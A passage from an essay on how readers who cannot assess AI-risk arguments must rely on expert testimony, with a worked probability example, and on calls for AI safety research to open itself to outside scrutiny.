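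Suppose a reader can barely judge the argument. He finds the case convincing 60 per cent of the time when a competent judge would see something alarming in it, and 40 per cent of the time when the judge would not. His own opinion raises his estimate only from 5 to 6 per cent. A warning from one of the thinkers in that example should then raise it to 15 per cent, and a second warning to 20. He ends up almost where the expert reader did, and nearly all of the increase comes from testimony.

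Any reader can check Good's claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity. But hardly anyone can judge whether improvements in AI will become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, or whether the systems companies are now training will pursue goals in the way Omohundro assumes. On those questions, even careful readers have to rely on people who know more.

That reliance is reasonable only if the people who know more face criticism from others who can spot their errors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks when they built their own intellectual world outside the universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and document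 their methods so that outsiders could challenge their claims. A reader who can't follow the research would then at least know that unfriendly experts had been able to check it.

Until then, the origin stories matter most to readers who are least able to judge the arguments. They should want to know whether a speaker works for an AI company or learned his opinions in a club, because the speaker's word is most of the evidence they have.
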